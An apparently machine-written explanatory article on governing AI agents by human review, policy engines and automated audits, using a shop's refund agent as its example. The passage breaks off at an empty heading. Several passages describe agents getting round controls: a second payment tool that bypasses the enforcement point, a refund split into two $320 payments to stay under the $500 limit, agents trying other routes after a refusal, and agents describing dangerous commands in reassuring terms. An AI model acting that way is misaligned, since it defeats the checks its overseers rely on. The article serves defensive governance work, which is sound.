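# Governing AI agents by manual review, policy-driven controls and self-enforcing auditing

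## What the three levels of governance are

Governance of AI agents is how an organisation decides what its agents may do, stops or repairs what they should not do, and keeps evidence of both. It takes three broad forms. People can review what the agents do, software can check each step an agent proposes against written rules, or an automated audit can continuously monitor the agents' record and stop or correct an agent without waiting for a person. Writers on the subject often rank the three as levels of maturity with human review at the bottom, which implies that the automated levels can take over work that people now do. The main question for anyone setting up or judging such governance is how much of that work the automated levels can take over.

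### Agents and their actions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, payment services or code. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers systems "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems". Software agents date back to the 1990s (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, 2025), but the early ones mostly followed scripts and did one narrow job, such as retrieving information. An agent built on a large language model breaks a goal into steps and picks its tools as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

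An action is a single step in which an agent reads or changes something outside the model. It is usually a tool call, a structured request to another program, such as looking up an order or refunding $640 to a card.

Governing actions is harder than reviewing text, mostly because of timing. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, starts from the observation that people can review, ignore, correct or discard text, while an action may already have changed a record, exposed data or created an obligation. An agent can also write correct text and still act wrongly. Sure gives two hypothetical examples, a finance agent that summarises a policy correctly and then calls the wrong approval tool, and a procurement agent that identifies the right supplier but acts under the wrong person's authority. A reviewer who read only what these agents wrote would miss both errors.

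The speed and volume of agents' actions also make manual review harder. According to TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk*, agents call tools and trigger other systems in milliseconds, too fast for weekly review meetings. Singapore's guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, states that humans must stay accountable for agents that can update a customer database or make a payment, but that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

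### Four questions that separate the levels

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action. The three levels are families of controls that differ in who or what decides, whether the decision comes before or after the action, what happens when a violation occurs, and what evidence remains.

Manual review is governance in which a person approves actions beforehand or inspects them afterwards.

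In policy-driven control, software checks each proposed action against machine-readable rules written by people. A policy engine applies the rules and decides whether to allow, deny or escalate the action. Escalating an action means sending it to a person because the automated check is not allowed to decide it alone. Every action must pass through an enforcement point, which carries out the engine's decision.

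Self-enforcing auditing is an automated process that continuously examines an agent's audit log and itself triggers a stop, a loss of permission or a repair. The audit log records the agent's actions, the rules applied to them, and the decisions and approvals given. It is protected so that neither the agent nor the people who run it can secretly rewrite it.

| | Manual review | Policy-driven control | Self-enforcing auditing |
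|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | A person | A policy engine, with a person for escalated actions | An automated audit, using tests and responses that people set in advance |
| Before or after the action | Either | Before | After |
| What happens on a violation | The reviewer refuses the action, or reports it and arranges a repair | The enforcement point blocks the action or holds it for a person | The audit stops the agent, removes a permission or starts a repair |
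| What evidence remains | An approval or a review note, if the reviewer makes one | A log entry for each decision, with the rule behind it | The audit log, each finding and the response to it |

### One refund at each level

Suppose an online shop's AI customer-service agent issues 2,000 refunds a day under one rule, that a person must approve any refund above $500. A customer writes that a laptop arrived broken and asks for her $640 back.

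Under manual review, the agent may only draft the refund. An employee opens the case, looks at the order and the photograph, and approves the refund before any money moves. The shop could also let the agent pay immediately and have an employee inspect a sample of refunds the next morning, but then a mistake costs $640 until somebody recovers it. Approving all 2,000 refunds beforehand, at one minute each, takes more than 33 hours of work a day, or the full shifts of more than four people.

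Under policy-driven control, the agent sends its refund call with the amount, the order number and the card. The call can reach the payment service only through the enforcement point, where it stops while the policy engine checks it. The engine compares the $640 refund with the $500 limit, finds no approval and returns "escalate". A supervisor approves, the refund goes through, and the audit log records the call, the version of the rule, the supervisor's name and the time. For a $60 refund, the engine returns "allow" and no person sees it. Sure describes the same arrangement with a larger sum, where a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but the instruction must not go out until the approval condition is met.

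Now suppose the $640 went out with no approval at all, because a developer had connected the agent to a second payment tool that bypasses the enforcement point. This is where self-enforcing auditing has something to do. The audit matches every payment in the payment provider's records with an approval in the audit log, and for this payment there is no match. It withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds, puts the $640 on a list for recovery and notifies the owner. The same audit might catch an agent that settled the laptop complaint with two refunds of $320. Each of those passes the $500 check, and passes it correctly. (A better rule would add up refunds per order, so the policy engine could catch this one too, provided that somebody had thought of it.)

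The audit acts after a refund has been paid. If the agent makes 2,000 refunds a day, working around the clock, that is about 83 an hour, so an hourly audit can let that many bad refunds through before it reacts to the fault behind them. Self-enforcing auditing is the level above policy-driven control but a poor substitute for it, because auditing only limits how many unwanted actions follow the first, while policy-driven control prevents the first.

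Any check, human or automated, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of unwanted actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. If 40 of the day's 2,000 refunds are unwanted and the check stops 36 of them, the miss rate is 4 in 40, or 10%. If it also stops 98 of the 1,960 acceptable refunds, the false-block rate is 5%. Even at 5%, the staff have 134 stopped refunds to look at, and only about a quarter of them are unwanted.

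"Unwanted" actions here include some that break no rule. A $480 refund to a fraudster satisfies the $500 rule but still counts as a miss. So a policy engine can apply its rules without error and still have a high miss rate.

### Where the levels come from

The habit of grading organisations in stages comes from software engineering. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, with help from the Mitre Corporation, began work on a method by which the US government could assess its software contractors. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, trace the idea to Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free*, which described five stages in adopting quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues adapted the stages to software at IBM, under the direction of Watts Humphrey, and Humphrey brought them to the institute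 and added the notion of maturity levels. The resulting model has five:

- Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort.
- Repeatable: basic project management lets teams repeat earlier successes.
- Defined: the organisation documents a standard process and all projects use a version of it.
- Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products.
- Optimizing: it uses those measurements to keep improving the process.

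In the 1993 document, Paulk and colleagues call Levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory", with too few examples to support general conclusions, and say they defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries. There is similarly little experience with the highest level of governance for AI agents. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which grades the automation of AI assurance, places fully autonomous audit agents at its highest level and describes that level as still in the future.

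Maturity models also set an order for their levels. Paulk and colleagues argue that skipping levels is counterproductive because practices without a foundation fail under pressure, though they allow that an organisation can profit from individual higher-level practices early on. Bhattacharya, Rahut and De (2014), in *Audit Maturity Model*, applied the five-level pattern to auditing itself and claimed that a higher level is impossible without the lower ones, but they offer no data for this. The order only partly holds for agents. An automated audit does need both a rule and a record to compare with it, but policy-driven control doesn't depend on manual review in the same way. The shop can enforce its $500 limit on the agent's first day, before anyone has reviewed a refund.

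Continuous auditing developed separately, in accounting. Auditors traditionally tested a sample of transactions on a fixed cycle, perhaps months after the events. *Continuous Process Audit System* (Bell Laboratories, 1989) set out a method for auditing large database systems and contrasted it with the traditional approach. The company applied the method early on to its own billing data. The profession has since adopted the idea. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2025) describes a shift from periodic evaluation of samples to ongoing evaluation of larger ones. Continuous tests can still run at intervals, depending on the risk and the pace of the business. The guide suggests testing for duplicate payments daily, payroll every pay period and purchase cards monthly.

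In that tradition the auditors warn and recommend, and management acts. Self-enforcing auditing removes the handover, and this is the new part.

### A written policy and an enforced one

The shop can put its $500 rule in three places: the staff handbook, the instructions given to the agent's model, or the enforcement point. The rule forces a refund to wait only if it is at the enforcement point. TechTarget says that without a system that checks what agents do at runtime, policies are "merely documents". Instructions to the model often work, but nothing outside the model holds the payment if the model doesn't follow them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a control architecture for company agents, therefore puts organisations that rely on prompt-level guardrails and informal review at its lowest level.

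The questions in *AGL-1* (2026) help managers find out whether their governance exists only as policy language, as isolated controls in single projects, or as one control layer across the enterprise. Isolated controls are a halfway state, in which the refund team enforces its limit while the team that runs the voucher agent relies on a paragraph in the handbook.

Logging does not close this gap either. Sure argues that logs, dashboards and records of human review can all be in good order while the system still fails at the point where an action takes effect. For example, a perfect record of an unapproved $640 refund gives auditors evidence, but the money has already been paid out.

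### Monitoring and auditing

Accountants distinguish continuous monitoring from continuous auditing by who does the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes three lines: operational managers, who own the risks; functions such as compliance and risk management, which oversee them; and internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance. The first two lines do continuous monitoring and the third does continuous auditing, although the techniques are often much the same. The IIA warns that auditors who take ownership of the monitoring may impair their independence.

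By that standard, the name "self-enforcing auditing" is misleading. Software that withdraws an agent's permission to pay is operating a control, which is management's job. The term is convenient, but "auditing" here does not imply independent review. Independent assurance requires someone who neither built nor ran the controls to test them. The IIA has internal auditors do this for management's monitoring by examining the anomalies it detected, how management responded, and the security of the monitoring process. An automated audit of a refund agent needs the same independent testing.

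Alerting can also be confused with self-enforcement, but only a system that acts by itself is self-enforcing. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) defines continuous assurance as a recurring process that collects evidence, detects failures and routes the information to the responsible owner. This is useful, but a person still has to act on that information. If the shop's alert arrives at three in the morning and the owner reads it at nine, the agent has issued another 500 refunds.

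### The agent's autonomy and the maturity of its governance

An agent's autonomy is how much it can do unaided. The maturity of its governance is how well the organisation can prevent, detect and correct what the agent does wrong. The two vary independently. A refund agent that handles whole complaints alone may have no enforced rules, while an agent that only looks up delivery dates may be controlled by a strict policy engine.

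*AgentStripes* (2026), which surveys maturity models for agents, classifies scales of autonomy separately from models of security controls. The model in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) combines the two. Level 1 means single-purpose chatbots working in isolation, Level 2 adds shared access controls and logging, and by Level 4 a central orchestrator sets priorities and coordinates agents across workflows. The orchestrator remains subject to oversight and safety constraints. A hospital's rise on this scale therefore doesn't show whether it has gained better controls, more capable agents, or both.

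### What three levels leave out

The three-level scheme is a simplification, and published models use more levels and other names. *The CASE Framework* has five, from "Ad hoc" to "Autonomic", and Sure has five for each of twelve dimensions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) has six, which its author offers as an organising tool without empirical validation. The advantage of the three-level scheme is that a person with access to the system can check the four answers on which the levels are based.

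Real systems also mix the three. Sure recommends automating some actions, requiring confirmation or dual approval for others, and never delegating certain ones to an agent. A sensible refund agent would have the policy engine decide refunds up to $500, a supervisor decide larger ones, and an automated audit cover all refunds. The same agent might also change delivery addresses with no check. Levels therefore apply to kinds of action, and one agent can be at several levels at once.

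## Working out which level an agent is at

To find out whether anything would stop a bad refund, the owner of the refund agent has to score the agent action by action. Surveys tend to assess governance for a whole company. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, in which only 21% of companies had a mature governance model for AI agents. In *The CASE Framework*, all 35 scored deployments were in the lowest of five maturity bands. Neither result helps the owner work out whether a bad refund would get through.

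### From a list of agents to a score

The first step is to list every agent, including those that nobody has declared. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) describes five patterns of "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of agents in a business: agents that duplicate each other, shadow agents that run without approval, orphaned agents that no longer have an owner, agents whose permissions keep growing, and chains of agents that delegate work unmonitored. Checking what uses each credential that can issue a refund or write to the customer database works better than asking each department what it runs, which won't turn up the shadow agents. However, an agent that borrows an employee's login will still look like the employee.

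The next step is to list each agent's consequential actions. The list should be based on the agent's tools and permissions, because a description of its purpose leaves out whatever a developer added for convenience. Sure's examples of consequential actions include payments, changes to access rights, disclosures of data and messages to customers. One tool can cover several actions. For example, the shop's order tool can both look up an order and change its delivery address. A $60 refund and a $640 refund need separate entries because different controls apply to them.

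For each action, the assessor finds the control by tracing a call from the agent to the system it changes. The assessor then notes who or what decides whether the action is allowed, when that decision is made, what happens on a violation and what record remains. The control must cover every route to the system. For example, a refund limit is not enforced if the agent can use a second payment tool that bypasses the check.

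The assessor then asks for evidence. *AgentStripes* rates a capability separately from the strength of the evidence for it, which ranges from documentation to independent testing. The model has eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, and no agent can get more than two without evidence from actual runs. In a first application to 30 public code repositories, using only code and documentation, 17 agents got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 were not assigned a level because the language models acting as judges lacked the files they needed. An assessor in the same position should also write "unknown" rather than guess.

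For the refund agent, proof is fairly easy to produce. In a test copy of the system, someone sends a $640 refund without approval and checks that the enforcement point holds it. They then add the approval, resend the refund and check that it goes through, because a system that refused everything would pass the first check. Sure calls the second attempt a replay and wants a receipt from each attempt, recording who asked, under what authority, which version of the rule applied and what the system decided. Ideally, someone outside the team that built the control runs the test.

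Scores also depend on which evidence the assessor sees. When the judges in *AgentStripes* rated the same evidence a second time, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Two people assessing the same agent should therefore agree on the list of evidence before they compare results.

### CAGE-1's twelve dimensions

CAGE-1, Sure's framework, rates an agent on twelve dimensions: identity and authority, policy enforcement, retrieval trust, memory integrity, tool safety, planning control, human oversight, audit and replayability, conflict and boundary handling, failure behaviour, operational readiness, and business fitness. Each dimension gets one of five levels:

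- 0, Uncontrolled: the behaviour is absent, unknown or unmanaged.
- 1, Manual: it depends on human review or another manual process.
- 2, Defined: a document describes it, but software does not consistently carry it out.
- 3, Enforced: software enforces it at runtime.
- 4, Assured: software enforces it, and the organisation monitors it, keeps evidence and can replay decisions.

Sure wants an agent to reach Level 3 or 4 on the high-risk dimensions before it goes into production. The standard rises with the harm the agent could do, so an agent that summarises public FAQs needs less evidence than one that can issue refunds.

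Sure uses the $75,000 payment mentioned earlier as a worked example. Company policy requires an extra approval for payments above $50,000, the requester may create payments but not approve them, and the agent's memory shows that the company has paid the vendor before. Without CAGE-1's controls, the agent scores 1 on tool safety, audit, conflict handling and failure behaviour, 2 on identity and policy enforcement, and 3 on business fitness. With them, it scores 4 on everything except business fitness, which stays at 3. Both the case and the scores are invented, so the example shows how to use the scale but is not evidence that the controls work. The business fitness score also fits the scale poorly, because Level 3 means that software enforces something at runtime, and it is hard to see how software could enforce business fitness.

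The order of the lower levels is also questionable. "Defined" ranks above "Manual", so a shop whose handbook has a $500 refund rule that no software applies would score higher than one where a supervisor approves every refund, even though the second shop is safer. The ranking makes sense only as a measure of progress towards automation, because someone must write a rule down before anyone can code it. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show that a control works better than one that scores 1.

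Sure suggests starting with two or three agents and spending a month on their boundaries and owners, a month on evidence and tests, and a month on scoring and deciding.

### OWASP's grid

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes guidance on software security, also takes the type of agent into account. Its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, is a grid with the type of agent on one axis and the maturity of its governance on the other.

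According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the first axis has six tiers. They run from tools that employees adopt without approval (AT0), through assistants that a vendor fully controls (AT1), AI platforms that use the organisation's data (AT2), agents that non-programmers configure (AT3) and agents that write and run code (AT4), to agents that the organisation builds itself (AT5). The second axis has four levels:

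- Level 0, Unaware and ad hoc: there are no policies for agents, and logging is minimal.
- Level 1, Experimentation without guardrails: pilots run without defined limits on the agent's autonomy.
- Level 2, Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop: formal policies exist, a person must take part in high-impact decisions, and monitoring is periodic.
- Level 3, Integrated, continuous oversight: the organisation has real-time dashboards, kill switches and machine-readable policies that software enforces.

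These lists may be incomplete. According to the same article, the first axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems and the second to adaptive automated enforcement, but the lists have no separate entries for these. Anyone scoring agents with the grid should take the tiers and levels from OWASP's report, not press coverage.

An organisation places each agent workflow in a cell, which is green if the governance suits the deployment, yellow if the security team may not see everything, and red if the governance is inadequate for the agent. To get out of a red cell, the organisation can either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. The second option is often cheaper. For example, a shop that cannot check address changes can remove the agent's address-change tool the same day.

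### How the scales map onto the three levels

| Governance of an action | CAGE-1 | OWASP's model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 Uncontrolled | Levels 0 and 1 |
| A written rule that no software applies | 2 Defined | Parts of Levels 1 and 2 |
| Manual review | 1 Manual | Level 2 |
| Policy-driven control | 3 Enforced or 4 Assured | Part of Level 3 |
| Self-enforcing auditing | No equivalent | Part of Level 3, if the kill switch works without a person |

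An agent can reach "Assured", CAGE-1's top level, with monitoring that only sends alerts, so the assessor has to ask separately what happens after a finding and whether a person has to make it happen. The level is easy to mistake for self-enforcing auditing because it requires monitoring and evidence.

OWASP's Level 3 has a similar ambiguity. A kill switch that an engineer presses is a manual control, however good the engineer's dashboard is. In OWASP's Level 2, "policy-defined" refers to formal policies and a human decision, which is manual review rather than policy-driven control.

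### Scoring the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of five kinds. The table rates policy enforcement for each kind on CAGE-1's scale.

| Action | Times a day | What the assessor finds | Governance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 6,000 | The enforcement point allows only the customer's own orders | Policy-driven control | 3 |
| Refund up to $500 | 1,900 | The policy engine decides, replays work, and an hourly audit can stop the agent | Policy-driven control and self-enforcing auditing | 4 |
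| Refund above $500 | 100 | The enforcement point holds the refund for a supervisor, and the same audit applies | All three | 4 |
| Email a customer | 1,960 | The handbook forbids promises of compensation | Written rule only | 2 |
| Change a delivery address | 40 | Nothing | None | 0 |

The five scores average 2.6 (13 ÷ 5). Weighting each action by how often it happens raises the average to 3.0, so the shop could report that its agent is "Enforced". The weakest-link score, the lowest of the five, is 0.

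The weakest-link score is a more useful warning than the average. Anyone who can talk the agent into changing an address can have a stranger's laptop delivered to their own home, and excellent controls on refunds do nothing to prevent it. Weighting the average by volume makes it a worse guide, because rare actions then barely count, and they are often the expensive ones.

OWASP's grid can hide the same problem. It puts the whole workflow in one cell, for a custom agent with governance somewhere between Levels 2 and 3. Only a table of actions shows that the workflow includes an address change with no check.

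### Averages and weakest links

CAGE-1 has no formula for combining its scores, although the requirement of Level 3 or 4 on high-risk dimensions works as a weakest-link rule. *The CASE Framework* criticises existing maturity models for averaging and proposes a compromise, a composite score that gives the weakest part most of the weight. For example, if the weakest action had 60% of the weight and the plain average 40%, the refund agent would score about 1.0. The strictest version is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero.

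The choice of score affects which improvements get funded. Improving order lookups from 3 to 4 raises the refund agent's average from 2.6 to 2.8 but leaves its weakest-link score at 0. Putting an enforced rule on address changes raises the average to 3.2 and the weakest-link score to 2, the score for emails. A manager can make progress towards a target average through whichever improvements are easiest, but has to fix address changes to raise the weakest-link score.

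*AgentStripes* uses a mixed scheme that combines a weighted total with minimum requirements for each level. In its trial on 30 repositories, the minimum requirements, not the weights, decided the levels. The evidence is limited to this one trial, and the researchers revised the rules after seeing the first results.

Weakest-link scoring also has faults. If the agent could also change a customer's preferred language without any check, the score would be 0 until that was governed, even though the action is minor. The minimum also doesn't reflect progress elsewhere, so a shop that fixes four out of five ungoverned actions still scores 0. And the more items an assessor rates, the more likely it is that one gets a low score by mistake.

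Most of these problems go away if the shop sets a required score for each action based on the harm it could do, then reports which actions fall short. *Agentic AI Security Capability Maturity Model* (2026), a proposal for measuring agent security, makes the distinction this relies on between capability, which a maturity model measures, and exposure, which a risk assessment covers. The shop might require 3 for refunds and address changes, 2 for emails and nothing for language preferences. Its report would then list only address changes, which need 3 and have 0.

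### Whether higher levels have fewer incidents

Scoring agents is worthwhile only if those with higher scores do less harm. The evidence usually cited for this link comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

Acharya's maturity model has five levels and covers 12 areas of governance. Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios and the five levels, or 30 for each combination if they were evenly divided. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1, scored 94.3% lower on an index of agent sprawl and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively. However, the maturity level is an input to the simulation, so a company at Level 5 can have fewer incidents only if the simulation's rules make its controls prevent more of them. The 96.4% therefore follows from those rules, and real companies might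 see a far smaller reduction. Acharya also reports that the differences between all levels are statistically significant, but this adds little because running a simulation more times can make almost any difference significant.

The other simulation tests Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), the framework in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*. UALM combines a register of agents, mediation between agents that conflict, limits on patient data, runtime enforcement of policy, and a process for retiring agents and revoking their credentials. The simulation covers six months at three invented healthcare organisations, which start with 4, 10 and 22 agents. It tests each organisation under four conditions: no governance, a register alone, generic risk management loosely modelled on NIST's framework, and full UALM. Each combination of organisation and condition has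 1,000 runs, for a total of 12,000.

Each month, random events affect the agents. An agent has an 8% chance of drifting from its approved scope, for example, and a 5% chance of losing its owner, with adjustments for some riskier agents. Governance then detects some share of the events. The result follows from this share, which the modellers set at 78 to 92% for UALM, 25 to 50% for generic risk management and zero for no governance. With these rates, UALM reduced incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance.

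The simulation's outputs follow directly from its inputs. In the model, UALM is 50% effective in the first month and 97% effective in the sixth, with an average of about 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by 78% gives 61 to 72%, close to the simulation's reported rates of 62 to 74%.

The paper's own maturity scale has four levels, and an organisation moves up only when it meets all seven thresholds for the next one, which is weakest-link scoring in its strict form. Only UALM organisations ever reached Level 2, and they did so in just 18.5% of runs for the small organisation, 19.5% for the medium one and 21.1% for the large one. The averages for the medium organisation after six months show why:

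| Measure | Level 2 requires | UALM | Generic risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | at least 80% | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| Median time to revoke credentials | at most 14 days | 3.1 days | 15.5 days |
| Tool calls logged | at least 60% | 86.5% | 54.9% |
| Agents without an active owner or approval | at most 10% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Workflows limited to the minimum patient data | at least 60% | 71.7% | 40.5% |
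| Agents outside their approved configuration | at most 15% | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| Incidents per agent per month | at most 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The average UALM organisation passes six of the seven tests, one barely, and fails on incidents. Generic risk management fails all seven, four by a modest margin. The paper treats this as evidence that the scale can distinguish good governance from bad. However, the same researchers chose both the thresholds, based on expert judgement, regulatory expectations and assumption, and the detection rates that determine which condition meets them. With slightly easier thresholds for incidents and drift, most UALM runs might have reached Level 2 without any change in governance.

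The paper describes its results as projections and acknowledges that no data from real UALM deployments exist. In its sensitivity tests, UALM still cut incidents by 56% when events were 50% more common and the number of agents grew twice as fast. A separate test varies how quickly governance takes hold. The paper describes no test that varies the gap in detection rates between UALM and its rivals, which is the assumption that matters most for the comparison.

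The simulation is more informative about stalled rollouts. When UALM got stuck at about 74% effectiveness, the medium organisation had 0.186 incidents per agent per month, compared with 0.111 when the rollout continued. The paper puts the loss at about 80% of the benefit, but its figures imply a little under half, since a 60% reduction to 0.111 means a rate of about 0.28 with no governance. Centralising the controls also creates a risk, because incidents rose about 2.8 times in months when the central system had an outage.

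So neither simulation shows that moving a real agent up a level reduces incidents. Showing that would require incident records from deployed agents, ideally from before and after the change.

### Whether a control suits the failure

*The CASE Framework* makes the more basic objection that maturity models such as Acharya's measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the way the system fails. The paper distinguishes four scales at which agents can fail (the single agent, groups of interacting agents, teams of people and agents, and automated fleets) and argues that each needs its own kind of control. For example, a guardrail that keeps one agent stable doesn't show how two hundred agents will affect each other.

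The shop can have this problem with only two agents. Suppose the voucher agent, like the refund agent, has an enforced limit of $500. A customer with a broken $640 laptop complains to both and receives a $400 refund and a $400 voucher. Each agent stayed within its limit and would score 4, but the shop has paid out $800 for a $640 laptop. Either agent's limit check could have caught this only if it also counted what the other agent had paid.

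The paper supports the objection with a review of documented agent failures in production, 82% of which involved more than one of its four scales. The researchers sorted the failures into categories they designed themselves, so the exact percentage should be read with some caution, but the laptop example doesn't depend on that figure.

One defense of maturity models is that the objection applies to some much more than others. CAGE-1 has a dimension for conflicts, and Sure tells evaluators to inject failures such as stale documents, poisoned memory and missing approvals, and watch what the system does. This tests how a control behaves, not just whether it exists. UALM's levels depend partly on the incident rate. UALM also has a layer for conflicts between agents, so that a discharge-planning agent cannot override a medication-safety agent while a clinical risk is unresolved.

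Another answer is that having some control comes first. The refund agent's address changes have none, so the debate about which science should govern them can wait until they have one.

The defender can also reply that the same objection applies to *The CASE Framework*, which has its own maturity scale. Nobody has shown that higher scores on that scale go with fewer failures, and the data could hardly show it because all 35 deployments are in the lowest band. The scores also come from public sources, and companies may not publish their internal controls.

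Still, the objection reveals a gap in the procedure above, because a table with one row per action can't capture harm from a combination of acceptable actions. Adding rows for totals fixes this. For the shop, one such row would be everything it pays a customer for a single order, in refunds and vouchers, across all its agents. If the two agents share no running total, that row scores 0.

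## Setting up manual review and knowing when it fails

In the refund agent's table, people decide only the refunds above $500. Manual review needs no code, so a shop with no policy engine could start reviewing all 2,000 daily refunds tomorrow. But someone has to decide how the review works, and several of its usual failures come from those decisions.

### Before or after, all or some

Approving an action beforehand is worth the delay when a mistake is hard to undo. The shop can sometimes recover a refund, but a laptop sent to a stranger's address is probably gone. When an action is easy to reverse, reviewing it afterwards saves customers the wait.

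*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reviewing only its outputs does not reliably catch its errors.

A quarterly inspection of the shop's refunds would come after about 180,000 of them, too late to save most of the money, but it could still reveal that supervisors routinely approve a certain kind of fraud. TechTarget's opinion piece *Building governance for machine speed* therefore goes too far when it calls periodic review of agents "essentially no review at all" on the grounds that an agent may make millions of decisions before a quarterly audit. Its author works for an analyst firm that does business with technology vendors.

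The number of actions to review is mostly a matter of staffing:

reviewers needed = actions per day × seconds per action ÷ (3,600 × productive hours per reviewer)

The earlier estimate of one minute per refund was optimistic. If a reviewer takes 90 seconds to open the order, look at the photograph and decide, 2,000 refunds a day take 50 hours. With six productive hours per reviewer, the shop needs 8.3 reviewers, so nine have to be on duty each day. If the shop pays refunds seven days a week and gives its staff two days off, it needs about 13 reviewers on the payroll.

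Reviewing a random 5% takes only 2.5 hours. If 40 of the day's refunds are unwanted, a sample of 100 contains two of them on average and has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers can therefore use the sample to notice a problem and estimate its size, but on average they don't see the other 38 unwanted refunds.

The shop also has about 100 refunds a day above $500, so a reviewer could check all of them before payment in the same 2.5 hours. It makes sense to do both, for five hours a day, because a single mistake costs most on a large refund and the random sample is the only check on the small ones. Sampling only the refunds that look suspicious would find more fraud per hour, but it can't show how much fraud there is among the rest.

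### What the reviewer sees

Approval requests vary a lot in how much information they give the reviewer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user has to guess, and many show the raw command, which technical users can often judge but others typically can't. Previews of the change are more informative, but products mostly offer them for file edits.

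Manual review can fail when agents send too many requests or unclear ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user approved a request that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. All the reports describe failures, so they can't show how often review works.

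The order of the information matters too, because the agent writes the description of its own proposed action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software that runs agents, requires an approval request to show the system's warning before the agent's words, since a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. It also suggests allowing one-tap approval only for requests without a warning, and letting people refuse but not approve from a locked phone. The supervisor's screen should therefore show "$640, limit $500, second refund on this order" before the agent's account of the broken laptop.

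A better display may not lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the third, each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Participants saw the standard list of steps and screenshots for every answer, and for four of the answers they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

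The checklist raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with or without it. The gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants who found an error did so faster with the checklist (230 seconds on average, compared with 271), but those who missed one were more confident (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

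One likely reason is that the ticks on the checklist followed the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. In the second study, which compared three designs, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements, although the tasks weren't balanced across designs. So a checklist for refunds is probably a good idea, but the tick beside "card matches the original payment" should come from the payment records, not the agent.

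### Time, refusal and the record

Reviewers who find errors tend to take longer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed those checks but contained a planted defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such silent defects, or 39%. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes where they failed.

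Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so a minimum review time might achieve little by itself. In 65 of the 71 cases where programmers missed a defect, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. This produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they misread it. Many just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

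The shop should base the 90 seconds on timings of careful reviewers handling real cases. It also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* states that a request must never be approved by default, and that stopping the agent must cancel its open requests so that a late approval has no effect. An unanswered refund request should go to another reviewer, and the refund should stay unpaid until a reviewer decides.

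Reviewers must also be able to refuse without penalty, and the penalty is usually informal. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, or if the manager counts cases closed per hour, refusing slows reviewers down and hurts their standing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes people clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. The shop can make refusing as easy as approving and keep approval counts out of performance reviews.

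A refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. According to the same study, agents look for alternative routes after a refusal, as they are designed to do. A refund agent that can't pay $640 might try two payments of $320, so the refusal should apply to the whole order, not only to that call.

The record should show who decided, when the request opened, when the reviewer answered, what the answer was and why. It should also include a copy of what the screen showed, because without one nobody can later tell whether the reviewer was careless or uninformed. Each decision should be linked to what happened next, such as a complaint or a fraud report.

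### How each failure shows in the data

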